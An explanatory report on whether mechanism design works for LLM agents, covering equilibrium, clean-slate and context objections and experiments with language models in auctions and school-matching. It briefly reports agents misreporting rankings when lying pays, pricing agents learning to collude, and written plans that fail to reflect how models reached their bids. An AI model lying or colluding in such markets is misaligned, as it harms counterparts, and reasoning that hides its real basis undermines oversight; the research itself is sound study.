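# Mechanism design for AI agents: the objections about equilibrium, rules made from scratch, and legal and human context

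## What mechanism design promises, the three objections, and the reply

Mechanism design is the branch of game theory that starts from a desired result and looks for rules that would lead self-interested participants to produce it. Game theory covers situations in which each participant's outcome depends on what the others do, and game theorists usually take the rules as given and work out how people will play. William Vickrey's 1961 analysis of auctions was an early success, and Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson shared the 2007 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for laying the theory's foundations. Its applications include voting rules, internet routing and the auctions in which advertisers buy space next to search results.

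Economists developed mechanism design with people and firms in mind, but software now does some of their bidding and bargaining. An LLM agent is a large language model that acts, for example by bidding or negotiating, on behalf of a person or firm, called its principal. Critics doubt that the theory's guarantees hold for such agents. Defenders think the theory may fit machines better than it fits people.

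### From a goal to a set of rules

Participants know things that the designer does not, such as what an item is worth to them or what a job would cost them. Economists call this private information a participant's type. The designer's goal is a rule that matches outcomes to types, such as giving the item to whoever values it most. To reach it, the designer publishes a mechanism, which is a set of rules for what each participant may do and what outcome and payments follow. The designer also has to predict how participants will play, because the design depends on that prediction. Suppose each person names a number and the highest number wins the item for free. This would meet the goal if people named what the item was worth to them, but everyone who wants it will name the largest number they can think of, so the designer learns nothing about who values it most.

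The standard prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per participant, from which nobody gains by changing only their own. Some games allow a firmer prediction because a participant has a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whether the other cooperates (4 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0), so defecting is a dominant strategy and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. This is the simplest social dilemma, a situation in which each participant gains by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated.

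A mechanism is strategy-proof if reporting one's true preferences is a dominant strategy. Suppose five colleagues must agree on one office temperature. Their ideals are 18, 19, 20, 22 and 24 degrees, and each likes a temperature less the further it is from their ideal. If the thermostat is set to the average of their reports, the colleague who wants 24 can report 40 and raise the result from 20.6 to 23.8. If it is set to the median, the result is 20, and reporting 40 changes nothing. That colleague can move the median only by reporting below 20, which moves it further from 24. Under the median rule, no colleague can do better than to report their true ideal, whatever the other four report, so the rule is strategy-proof.

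Such rules are rare. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when at least three outcomes are possible and participants may rank them in any order, the only strategy-proof rules are those that let one participant decide. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda written largely at DeepMind, describes "islands of possibility" where preferences have more structure. The median rule works in one such setting, and mechanisms with payments, such as the second-price auction, work in another. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the runner-up's bid.

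### The revelation principle and its fine print

Designers could in principle choose among countless auctions, ballots and bargaining procedures, but the revelation principle narrows the search. If a mechanism produces some outcome in equilibrium, there is also a mechanism in which participants only report their types, and reporting honestly is an equilibrium that produces the same outcome.

The proof starts with two participants, of types t and u, who play the actions s(t) and r(u) in the equilibrium of the original mechanism. Let g be the rule that turns actions into outcomes. A new program collects reports of t and u and carries out g(s(t), r(u)), so it plays each participant's equilibrium strategy for them. Suppose the first participant could gain by reporting a false type t′ while the second is honest. Then the same participant could have gained in the original mechanism by playing s(t′)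 instead of s(t), so s was not an equilibrium strategy. The same argument proves the version for dominant strategies if "while the second is honest" is replaced by "whatever the second reports". A designer can therefore consider only mechanisms with honest reporting, and if none of those achieves the goal, no mechanism does.

An auction shows what the principle assumes. Two bidders each value an item at some amount between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. The higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. If the rival bids half her value, a bid of b wins with probability 2b/100, so a bidder with value v expects to gain (v − b) × 2b/100, which is largest at b = v/2. The equilibrium is therefore for both bidders to bid half their values. In the honest version, bidders report their values and a program bids half of each reported value for them.

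The "half" depends on what bidders believe about each other's values. Suppose the rival's value never exceeds 50, and a bidder who values the item at 80 knows this. If the bidder reports 80 honestly, the program bids 40 and the bidder gains 40. Reporting 50 instead lowers the bid to 25, which still beats anything the program will bid for the honest rival, and raises the gain to 55. Honest reporting is therefore no longer an equilibrium, even though the rules are the same.

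The economist Robert Wilson warned in 1987 against this kind of dependence. He wrote that game theory is strong when it works out the consequences of trading rules that the participants all actually know, but weak when it also assumes that one participant's probability estimates about another's preferences are common knowledge. (Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.) "Only by repeated weakening of common knowledge assumptions will the theory approximate reality," he concluded. Economists turned this into the Wilson doctrine, a demand for "detail-free" mechanisms that work without such estimates, though Wilson was surprised to be credited with it. Strategy-proof mechanisms meet this demand because honesty is each participant's best strategy whatever they believe about the others. The revelation principle alone doesn't guarantee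 that a mechanism will meet it, or that the honest equilibrium will be the only one.

### The equilibrium objection

The case against mechanism design for AI agents is spread across several works, with no founding paper. Most of the people who wrote them are game theorists, or work in closely related fields, and want to extend the theory. Their arguments form three objections, grouped by what they attack.

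The equilibrium objection is that a mechanism guarantees its intended outcome only if the agents play the predicted equilibrium. If they play another equilibrium of the same game, or no equilibrium at all, the guarantee does not apply.

Even a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated by two players has the problem of multiple equilibria. Suppose a payoff in the next round is worth γ times the same payoff now, with γ below 1. One strategy is to cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. Two players who follow it each earn 3 a round, worth 3/(1 − γ) in total, while a player who defects first earns 4 once and 1 in every later round, worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when γ is at least 1/3. Permanent defection is an equilibrium for every γ, and game theorists' "folk theorems" show that a vast range of outcomes in between can also be equilibria.

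Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, consider the choice among equilibria an important and understudied problem. Each player may pick an equilibrium that is slightly better for itself, and the combination of their choices may not be an equilibrium. In experiments on such games, standard learning algorithms tend to end up in mutual defection without intervention. A designer also cannot count on computing the best equilibrium and recommending it, because that problem is NP-hard even for two players, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly.

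The same authors list ways in which AI agents differ from the players in textbooks. An agent may meet a copy of itself or be designed to forget its past. It may also be able to read the other agent's source code, or simulate that agent before moving. Any of these can change the equilibria. If two programs can read each other, they can sustain cooperation even in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, which a designer who treated them as strangers would miss. One program that supports this cooperates exactly when the other program is identical to itself. A sturdier program cooperates with probability 1% and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result.

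Copies also raise a doubt about whether an agent should always play its dominant strategy. Under evidential decision theory, a player should choose the action that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. In a prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy, that action is cooperation, since the copy will probably do the same. Philosophers have disputed this reasoning for half a century. If agents did follow it, two copies of one bidding program might both understate their values even in a strategy-proof auction, each treating its own low bid as evidence that the other will bid low.

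How often real agents behave in any of these ways is mostly unknown. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey for economists, finds "insufficient evidence on AI behavior", even for the models of the time. It reports experiments in which language models chose as if they were maximising expected utility, and other work that casts doubt on whether the models' preferences are stable. Small departures from textbook behaviour can grow when many agents respond to one another, and the survey leaves open whether economists will need new equilibrium concepts. Because this objection rests on missing evidence, it supports the claim that agents will misplay no more than the claim that they will play well. The objection is also stronger for a game with many equilibria, where an agent has to guess which one the others will play, than for a strategy-proof mechanism, where it only has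 to find its own best report.

### The clean-slate objection

The clean-slate objection is that a theorem about a mechanism alone may not hold when participants can also act outside its rules. In a proof, the designer writes the whole game, so participants have only the moves the rules list. Real designers change a game already under way, and participants can still make the moves they had before, such as striking side deals, leaving or going to court. This report calls everything participants can do outside the mechanism's rules the surrounding game.

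The office thermostat shows this. Under the median rule the result was 20 degrees, and no colleague could gain by lying. That changes if colleagues can pay each other. If the one who wants 20 reports 24 instead, the median rises to 22. The temperature is then two degrees closer to the ideal for the two who want 22 and 24, and two degrees further from it for the one who lied. If a degree is worth the same to everybody, the two can compensate the liar and still gain. The rule is still strategy-proof, because strategy-proofness only covers lies that a participant tells alone and unpaid.

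Economists do include one part of the surrounding game in their models, the freedom to walk away, and it limits what mechanisms can achieve. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private, no mechanism can secure every worthwhile trade without the risk of forcing one of them to trade at a loss. Since this one outside option creates such a limit, the rest of the surrounding game probably causes problems too.

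Political scientists and economists use the word "institution" for the rules, norms and enforcement, written or not, that shape how a group interacts. Dafoe and colleagues observe that institutions may emerge by trial and error before anybody designs them. In their example, file-sharing users at first refused to share with those who gave nothing back. Developers later codified this practice in software that slowed service for users who did not contribute.

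Game theorists can also analyse changes to an existing game, though the results are less encouraging than those for games designed from scratch. In the disarmament games that Conitzer and Oesterheld describe, players take turns giving up some of their own options, and each step can be verified before the next. Sometimes no sequence of steps leads to a good outcome, and deciding whether one exists is in general NP-hard. If players can rule out randomised strategies, however, they can always reach cooperation. Conitzer and Oesterheld think this condition suits AI agents, whose owners could take turns committing the necessary lines of code.

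### The context objection

In the model, a mechanism's payments and penalties happen automatically. The context objection is that the model omits who enforces the rules (a gap that troubled Hurwicz himself), which law applies when something goes wrong, and what the people behind the agents care about.

Hadfield and Koh argue that voluntary trade depends on property, contract and agency law, and that firms exist only because corporate law creates them. People developed these laws to govern dealings with each other. A court can hold a person to a bargain partly because the state can identify that person, but AI agents have no comparable system of identity and registration.

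One remedy would be to register every agent to a person or firm that is legally responsible for it. But legal systems seldom hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control, and a principal is ordinarily liable only for acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority. The limits of that authority are hard to determine when the agent's only instruction is to make a million dollars. Another remedy would be to let agents be sued in their own name, but they would then need assets that a court could seize. Under either remedy, a fine in a mechanism's rules works as a deterrent only if it can be collected from someone.

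A separate difficulty is that strategy-proofness concerns the preferences of whoever submits the report, which here is the agent and not its principal. Under a strategy-proof mechanism, an agent that misunderstands what its principal wants will honestly report the wrong preferences. Hadfield and Koh consider such gaps inevitable, since nobody can spell out in advance what they would choose in every case. People then get the wrong goods, and prices across the market may also stop reflecting what people want. The effect on prices disappears if each buyer is too small to move them and the agents' errors are independent and average out to zero. Agents that run on copies of one model are unlikely to make independent errors.

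People may also care about the rules themselves, apart from the results, and a designer who maximises the participants' payoffs does not account for this. In discussing centralised institutions, Dafoe and colleagues leave open whether the axioms of social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, are the right ones for groups of humans and machines. They expect that machine learning may produce mechanisms that perform better but are harder to understand, and they ask how much people value democratic voting for its outcomes and how much for its simplicity. They think growing mistrust of elections in several countries suggests that simplicity matters a good deal.

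### The reply

Defenders can accept much of this about people and still deny that it applies to machines. Jeffrey Rosenschein and Zlotkin (1994) gave the classic version of this reply in *Rules of Encounter*. They treated machine interaction at two levels, a "society of designers" and the artificial society of machines that results from the designers' decisions. The designers work like a standards committee, in which engineers from rival manufacturers meet before their machines interact and choose the protocol the machines will use to reach agreements. The engineers don't have to be altruistic, because each wants a protocol under which rivals cannot profit from building manipulative machines.

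Their best-known example involves two delivery agents on a ring road eight units long. The first has letters for two addresses, one unit from the post office in one direction and three units in the other. The second has a letter for the address directly opposite the post office. Working alone, each would walk eight units. If both declare their letters, they toss a coin to decide who walks the whole ring, so each walks four units on average.

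Now the first agent hides the nearby letter and claims that its round would take only six units. It cannot be asked to accept a deal that requires eight, so the second agent delivers both declared letters. The first agent delivers the hidden letter, which takes two units, so lying halves its work.

The designers can remove the temptation to lie by changing which deals the protocol allows. They can have a weighted coin assign all the declared letters to one agent, with the weight set to maximise the product of the two agents' declared savings. The liar then has a 3/8 chance of walking the ring and otherwise must still make the two-unit trip, so lying means walking 4.25 units on average, compared with 4 for honesty. Rosenschein and Zlotkin acknowledged that this remedy does not work for every kind of task, and they classified the settings in which it does.

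Two years later, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein explained why they thought game theory suited machines. In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan that a player adopts before the game and that determines all its responses. They wrote that this is an imperfect model of people but "quite appropriate for computers", which run on programs written in advance. Their answer to the problem of many equilibria was that the committee can publish a recommended strategy together with the protocol. If nobody gains by departing from that strategy, no designer has a reason to build anything else, and newcomers can join without upsetting the system.

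Parkes and Wellman (2015) restated the case for a later generation of AI in *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*. They say AI researchers are trying to build *machina economicus*, a synthetic version of the perfectly rational agent of economics. If researchers come close enough, economists' theories of rule design may prove more relevant to machines than to people, and the machines may interact through incentive systems quite unlike those made for humans.

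These arguments answer the equilibrium objection with programs that follow a published strategy. They answer the clean-slate objection with the software-mediated environment, where participants can act only through a program, so the designer who writes its code decides which moves are possible. They answer the context objection less well. Rules that nobody gains by breaking do need little policing, but the examples still depend on that context. The standards committee consists of firms, which exist because of corporate law, and each machine on the road is supposed to know already what its owner wants.

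The reply to the equilibrium objection is also dated. Zlotkin and Rosenschein had in mind programs whose designers wrote the strategy down, which still describes plenty of trading software but not LLM agents. Developers train LLM agents, and Hadfield and Koh conclude that even where such agents are optimisers, nobody can be sure what they are optimising. Parkes and Wellman's claim depended on machines coming close to rationality, and whether LLM agents come close enough has to be tested by experiment.

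Eight cases bear on the dispute, and they differ in which objection they test.

| Case | Objection it tests | Question for the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful auctions and matching rules played by language models | Equilibrium | Do agents find a dominant strategy where one exists? |
| Pricing agents that learn to collude | Equilibrium | Which outcome do learning agents reach, and can rules move them to another? |
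| Contracts and mediators added to an existing conflict | Clean-slate | Can an addition repair a game that the designer did not write? |
| Contracts that cannot cover everything | Clean-slate and context | What happens to conduct that the contract leaves out? |
| Transaction fees on Ethereum, a public blockchain | Clean-slate | Do rules that run as code hold against side deals? |
| Marketplaces built for AI agents | Equilibrium and clean-slate | How do agents behave in a market that somebody wrote from scratch? |
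| Advertising exchanges whose owner also takes part | Context | Who holds the designer to the published rules? |
| Trading and shopping agents in court | Context | Whose law and whose consent govern what an agent does? |

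## Truthful auctions and matching rules played by language models

The equilibrium objection should be weakest against strategy-proof mechanisms. Two of the best known are the second-price auction, which sells an item, and deferred acceptance, which assigns people to places at schools or firms without money. Researchers have had language models take part in both, and the results can be compared with decades of experiments with people.

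### The second-price auction

Suppose three bidders value an item at 10, 7 and 4. They submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid their values, the first bidder wins, pays 7 and gains 3. If the second bidder bids 11 while the others bid their values, the second bidder wins but pays 10, losing 3. Bidding low doesn't help either. If the first bidder bids 8, the price is still 7, and if the first bidder bids 6, the second bidder wins and the first gains nothing.

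The same reasoning works for any values. Let v be a bidder's value and m the highest rival bid. A winner pays m whatever the winning bid was, so the bidder wants to win when m is below v and lose when m is above v. Bidding v achieves both, without any need to estimate m. A higher bid changes the result only when m lies between v and the bid, and then the bidder pays more than the item is worth to them. A lower bid changes the result only when m lies between the bid and v, and then the bidder misses a profitable purchase. The argument depends on bidders knowing their own values and on the seller not inventing a rival bid to raise the price.

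According to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), Vickrey devised the second-price auction as a small reform of the first-price auction, in which the winner pays their own bid. In the earlier first-price example, two bidders each bid half their value. With a third bidder, each bids two thirds in equilibrium. But bidding two thirds is best only if the other two bidders do the same, and agents that learn to bid by trial and error may settle on something else.

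A bidding mistake in a second-price auction reduces efficiency only if it changes the winner. If three bidders value an item at 10, 7 and 4 and each bids 10% below their value, the bids are 9, 6.3 and 3.6. The bidder who values the item most still wins, and only the seller is worse off, receiving 6.3 instead of 7. If only the first bidder underbids, offering 6, the item goes to the second bidder, who values it 3 less, and economists count that 3 as lost efficiency.

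People often make mistakes in these auctions. In an experiment that John Kagel and Dan Levin published in 1993, 67% of bids in second-price auctions were above the bidder's value, 27% were equal to it and 6% were below it. So participants may not find a dominant strategy even when one exists, and this was a problem for mechanism design long before anyone proposed letting software bid.

### Obvious strategy-proofness

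The economist Shengwu Li answered with a stricter test in 2017. He called a mechanism obviously strategy-proof if, at every point where a participant could first depart from honest play, the worst possible outcome of staying honest is at least as good as the best possible outcome of departing.

A sealed-bid second-price auction fails this test. Suppose the bidder with a value of 7 is considering a bid of 11. The worst result of an honest bid is losing and gaining nothing, while the best result of bidding 11 is that both rivals bid zero and the bidder gets the item for free, gaining 7. An honest bid would also gain 7 against those rivals, but the bidder sees this only by holding the rivals' bids fixed and comparing the two options. The bidder then has to repeat the comparison for every other set of rival bids.

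An ascending clock auction passes this test. The price starts at zero and rises in small steps, and at each step every bidder either stays or leaves for good. The last bidder remaining wins and pays the price at which the second-to-last bidder left. An honest bidder stays until the price reaches their value for the item. Suppose the price is 5 and the bidder's value is 7. Leaving now gains nothing, while staying and planning to leave at 7 gains nothing at worst. When the price reaches 7, leaving still gains nothing, and staying can only win the item for 7 or more, which gains nothing at best. The bidder never has to think about what the rivals are doing.

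If everyone is honest, the sealed auction and the clock auction have the same winner and the same price. The revelation principle therefore gives a designer no reason to prefer the clock auction, but people play it better. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) estimates from published experiments that people's bids miss the honest bid by about 9% on average in a sealed auction and by 3.5% in a clock auction with the same kind of values.

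### Language models as bidders

Shah and colleagues wanted to know whether language models could stand in for people when designers test new auctions. They ran more than 1,000 auctions. Nearly all the laboratory auctions had three bidders, and all the bidders in an auction ran on the same model. Each prompt contained the rules, the bidder's value for the item and an instruction to maximise expected profit. In the main experiments, the bidders had one chance to bid and saw no results from earlier auctions.

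The table shows the average distance between actual bids and the bids theory recommends, as a percentage of the average recommended bid. In second-price and clock auctions, the recommended bid is the bidder's value. In the rows marked "related values", part of each bidder's value is common to all bidders, so a bidder with a high value can expect its rivals to have high values too. Bidders still know their own values exactly. The figures for people are approximate because Shah and colleagues had to reconstruct them from summary statistics.

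| Auction | People | Llama-3-8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, unrelated values | 24.8 | 38.2 | 27.1 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 0.1 |
| Second-price, unrelated values | 5.6 | 54.9 | 3.0 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 0.2 |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3 | 53.1 | 8.0 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 1.4 |
| Open clock, related values | 3.5 | too few bids | too few bids | 0.8 | 5.7 | no bids |
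| Closed clock, related values | 5.8 | too few bids | 1.3 | 0.5 | too few bids | no bids |

The small model, Llama-3-8B, did very badly in all of the auctions. The three larger models without extended reasoning did about as well as people in the sealed auctions. Like people, they did much better when they had a dominant strategy than when they had to work out how much to discount their bids. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, bid almost exactly what theory recommends in every sealed auction in the table.

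When the models erred, they mostly bid too low, whereas people tend to bid too high. In the second-price auction with unrelated values, 81% of GPT-4o's bids that missed its value by more than 2% were too low, as were all of Gemini's, though about two thirds of Claude's were too high. The bidders' written plans suggest that the low bids came from misapplying a strategy for first-price auctions. This explanation is simpler than tacit cooperation, which evidential decision theory would recommend because the bidders were copies of one model. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, collected thousands of such plans in a similar experiment. The most common idea in them was to bid just below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense in a first-price auction but not where the models used it. A plan may not reveal how a model really reached its bid, but when a plan named an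 amount, the bid nearly always matched it.

GPT-5-mini's results in the first-price auction are awkward for the equilibrium objection, because an agent in this game has to predict its rivals, and the model played the equilibrium to within 0.1%. But an auction with evenly spread values is a standard textbook exercise, so the model may have recalled the formula. It did much worse when the item was worth the same to everyone and each bidder had only a noisy estimate of that worth. The bidder with the most optimistic estimate tends to win such an auction, and a bidder who ignores this will overpay. GPT-5-mini missed the theoretical benchmark by 30% under first-price rules and by 15% under second-price rules. The second figure doesn't count against strategy-proofness, because a bidder who doesn't know its own value has no dominant strategy to find, but it does show how much strategy-proofness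 depends on bidders knowing their values.

The clock auction reduced bidding errors for every model with enough bids to judge. GPT-4o's average error fell from 10.7% to below 1%. Claude's fell from 9.6% to 5.7% and Gemini's from 8.0% to 1.3%, though each of these clock figures rests on only 46 bids. GPT-5-mini, the best bidder in the sealed auctions, recorded no clock bids. It stated the dominant strategy at the outset but did not complete the step-by-step procedure in any run.

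Zhu and colleagues found similar gains from the clock. With values between $0 and $49, the average bid from Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, rose from $5.30 below value in the sealed auction to $0.30 below it in the clock auction. They then kept the sealed auction and changed only the prompt. Telling bidders that a bid determines whether they win, not what they pay, reduced the average size of the error from $3.20 to $1.95. Explaining instead what happens if they win and if they lose reduced it to $1.29. Neither reduction quite reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance after correcting for the twenty prompts they tried. Asking bidders to think about what their rivals would do raised the error from $3.16 to $3.93, as one would expect if bidders don't need to forecast their rivals' behavior but are likely to act on a forecast if they make one.

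The bids improved after the prompt about winning and paying, but the explanations did not. None of the 600 plans written after that prompt repeated its central point. Anyone who checks an agent by reading its reasons could therefore miss both an improvement and a failure.

Changing the description of an auction is also less reliable than changing the auction itself. When Shah and colleagues described a sealed bid as the price at which the bidder would drop out of an imaginary clock auction, GPT-4o's error fell from 11.8% to 6.2%, but Gemini's rose from 5.0% to 9.3%. Gemini had the least room to improve because it was the most accurate of the three models before the change, but that doesn't explain why it got worse.

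Such errors don't reduce efficiency if every bidder shades its bid by the same proportion, because the right bidder still wins and only the seller loses money. Agents that share one model might do roughly this, since they share its biases. But Zhu and colleagues also saw sealed bids that were off by $10 to $20, and errors that large can easily give the item to the wrong bidder. These errors largely disappeared in their clock auctions. The researchers also deliberately chose models from 2024 and early 2025 that still made mistakes, and report that more capable models were already close to honest bidding. The equilibrium objection is therefore already out of date as a claim about what language models can do in a second-price auction.

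### Deferred acceptance

Matching is a harder test, because participants report a whole ranking and the rules take longer to explain. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published the deferred acceptance algorithm in 1962. Suppose students A, B and C apply to schools X, Y and Z, which have one place each.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | Y | X | Z |
| Student B | X | Y | Z |
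| Student C | X | Y | Z |
| School X | A | C | B |
| School Y | B | A | C |
| School Z | A | B | C |

Students apply to schools in the order they listed them. Each school provisionally holds the best applicant it has seen and rejects the rest. Rejected students then apply to their next choice.

1. A applies to Y, while B and C apply to X. Y holds A. X holds C and rejects B.
2. B applies to Y, which ranks B above A. Y holds B and rejects A.
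3. A applies to X, which ranks A above C. X holds A and rejects C.
4. C applies to Y, which keeps B and rejects C.
5. C applies to Z, which has a free place. Nobody is left without a school, so the provisional places become final.

A ends up at X, B at Y and C at Z. This outcome is stable, meaning that no student would rather be unmatched and no student and school both prefer each other to what they have. C would rather be at X or Y, but each of those schools ranks its assigned student above C. Stability removes one reason to bypass the mechanism, because a student and a school that preferred each other could ignore the official result and make their own arrangement.

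Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for the side that applies. Intuitively, a rejection doesn't hurt a student's chances at other schools, so there is no reason to put a safe school first. B applied to X first and was rejected, but could still take the place at Y that A had been holding. Even C, who got the worst result, couldn't have improved it by lying. If C had put Y first, the order of the rejections would have changed, but C would still have ended up at Z.

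The side that receives applications has no such guarantee. Suppose Ana prefers firm P and Ben prefers firm Q, but P would rather hire Ben and Q would rather hire Ana. If everyone is honest, each applicant gets their first choice. But if P claims that Ana is unacceptable, she applies to Q, Q drops Ben for her, and Ben applies to P, which gets the person it wanted. Alvin Roth proved that no mechanism can always produce stable matches and also make honesty a dominant strategy for both sides. When agents act for both applicants and employers, a designer who wants stable matches can therefore remove the incentive to lie for only one side.

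Stability has a price too. In the school example, A and B would both be happier if they swapped places, and C would be no worse off. But X ranks C above B, and C prefers X to Z, so after the swap C and X would have reason to make their own arrangement. Economists have proposed several alternatives that make different compromises:

- Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance looks for applications that displaced somebody without succeeding, as C's application to X did. It removes them and runs the procedure again, so that A and B get their first choices. A student can sometimes gain by lying, however.
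- Top trading cycles lets students trade their priorities. A has first claim on X and wants Y, B has first claim on Y and wants X, and they swap. It is strategy-proof for students and efficient for them, but not always stable.
- Random serial dictatorship lets students choose in a random order. It is strategy-proof, and it leaves no swaps that would benefit students, but it ignores the schools' rankings.
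- The Boston mechanism, once used by that city's public schools, makes each acceptance final. B would lose X to C and then find that A had already taken Y. B would have done better to put Y first.

People often lie under deferred acceptance, even though lying can't help them. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) cites a review of laboratory experiments in which between 30% and 70% of participants ranked honestly. A study of the match that assigns American doctors to residencies found that, despite the high stakes, a nontrivial share of applicants submitted rankings that did not fit their preferences. In one experiment, people were more honest under the efficiency-adjusted version of deferred acceptance, where lying can help them, than under the original.

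### Matching mechanisms against free negotiation

Hoshino and colleagues asked whether language models need a mechanism to reach a good match or can reach one just by talking. They created markets with five agents on each side and told every agent everyone's preferences. Having full information makes profitable lies easier to find, so this is a demanding test of honesty. They used two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2 with its extended reasoning switched off. The markets came in three versions (jobs, high schools and nurseries), each with five sets of preferences, and the researchers ran every combination 100 times.

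In the negotiated markets, agents exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds and could make, accept or reject formal applications. The researchers paired them at random each round in one variant and let the applying agents choose whom to approach in the other. In the markets with a mechanism, each applying agent submitted one ranking, and a program used the rankings to produce the matches. The agents on the receiving side made no decisions in these markets, so the trials do not test whether they would exploit the opportunity firm P had.

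The mechanisms usually did much better than random pairing or letting agents choose their own partners. Deferred acceptance produced a stable match in at least 86% of runs in every setting, compared with at most 60% for random pairing. Agents that chose their own partners mostly reached stable matches in less than 70% of runs, although in three settings they did so in 99% or 100%. Random serial dictatorship produced an efficient match, judged by the applicants' preferences, in at least 99% of runs in every setting, compared with at most 46% for random pairing. With one set of preferences, GPT-5.2 agents that chose their own partners reached efficient matches in 84% to 93% of runs, sometimes more often than the more complicated mechanisms did. Negotiation can therefore work, but a designer would have to know in advance that the agents' preferences suited it.

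The agents were also more honest than people. Hoshino and colleagues compared them directly on two sets of preferences, using results from an earlier human experiment. Under deferred acceptance, which is strategy-proof, 95% of the agents' rankings were honest, compared with about 55% of people's. Under the efficiency-adjusted version, where lying can help, the figures were 87% and about 70%. The agents were more honest under the strategy-proof mechanism, as theory predicts, but people were less honest under it.

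Some misreporting remained. Under deferred acceptance, honest rankings would have made every match stable, but false rankings made up to 14% of matches unstable in the worst setting, a job market. GPT-5.2 misreported more often when the prompt described jobs than when it described schools or nurseries, though the underlying problem was identical.

Top trading cycles is a more serious exception. It is strategy-proof, yet Gemini ranked honestly only about 70% to 90% of the time, less often than under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism, which is not strategy-proof. In some of the job markets, fewer than half the matches were efficient, although all would have been if the rankings had been honest. Hoshino and colleagues suspect that the procedure was too complicated for the models to follow. Rankings were almost always honest under random serial dictatorship, which can be explained in one sentence.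 Li's distinction between having a dominant strategy and being able to recognise it appears to matter for language models too.

The agents lied when it was easy and to their advantage. Under the Boston mechanism, they misreported often and usually got an equal or better match by doing so. Under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism, their lies often left them worse off. These results should be fairly reassuring to designers who rely on incentives, but discouraging to those who hope agents will be honest out of habit.

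Some agents also named the mechanism and its dominant strategy in their reasoning, although the prompts had mentioned neither. Their training data presumably described deferred acceptance. Zlotkin and Rosenschein imagined a committee that publishes a recommended strategy for designers to build into their machines, and the economics literature may already provide such strategies for well-known mechanisms. An agent facing a newly invented mechanism would have no published strategy to draw on, so these results may overstate how well agents would play new designs.

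Zhu and colleagues tested older models on deferred acceptance with four students and four schools. Individual models put between 1% and 8% of school pairs in the wrong order in the rankings they submitted. Telling the models that a rejection only redirects a student to the next choice cut the average error rate from 4.2% to 0.2%. Asking them to plan through the rounds made their rankings worse overall.

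A designer can't always replace such advice with an obviously strategy-proof version of the matching rule, as the clock is for auctions, because none exists for many sets of school priorities. Loops in the priorities prevent it, as in the example above, where X ranks A above C and C above B, while Y ranks B above A. Zhu and colleagues used priorities without loops so that they could replace the ranking with a series of questions, each asking whether a particular school was the student's favourite among those left. Two of the four models made no mistakes, but Claude 3.5 Haiku got 16 of 194 decisions wrong. These error rates aren't comparable with errors in complete rankings, so it isn't clear whether the questions helped.

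### Whether an agent has preferences to report

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the preferences. Each bidder's prompt stated its value and each applicant's prompt gave its true ranking, so an honest agent only had to copy a number or a list. Outside the laboratory, a principal may leave many of its preferences unstated, and the agent has to fill in the rest. A proof that honesty is the best policy is of little use if there is no settled preference to report.

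The evidence on whether language models choose as if they were maximising expected utility is mixed. Hadfield and Koh reported experiments by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues in which models did. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* that such results can depend on how researchers ask the question. Mazeika and colleagues had made the models pick one of two outcomes, such as saving ten lives in the United States or ten in Nigeria. When Khan and colleagues added the option of being indifferent, the main findings did not replicate. The same problem could arise in matching if an application form requires a strict ranking, because an agent with no preference between two schools would have to invent one.

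Khan and colleagues also put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They changed only the format, by reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of words. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Telling a model whose views to represent did not fix the problem. Even with optimised prompts, the responses were erratic and unlike those of the people the model was supposed to represent.

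Sensitivity to format is a particularly serious problem for mechanism design because the claim that a clock auction and a sealed auction give the same result assumes that a bidder's value for an item is the same in both. An agent that has to guess what an item is worth to its principal might bid 40 in a sealed auction but stay in a clock auction until 50. Both responses could be honest, in the sense that the agent had no strategic reason for either, yet neither would be a reliable measure of the item's worth to the principal.

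These findings, however, concern broad social values rather than specific matters such as the price of a flight. They also come from 2024 models and describe how a model behaves when its instructions don't specify preferences. The auction and matching experiments show that when the instructions contain a value or a ranking, capable models mostly use it faithfully. The practical question is therefore how much of a principal's preferences can be put into the instructions.

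Principals can instruct an agent more easily for strategy-proof mechanisms than for most others. In a second-price auction, the principal only has to tell the agent the most they would pay, and can leave out any beliefs about the other bidders. For deferred acceptance, a ranking is enough. But if an auction sells ten different items and the principal cares about which ones come together, there are 1,023 possible packages to value. Nobody will write down that many values, and Hadfield and Koh ask when an agent should fill the gaps using its own judgement and when it should go back to the person. A clock auction could make going back less of a burden, since the principal would only have to say whether the current price was still acceptable.

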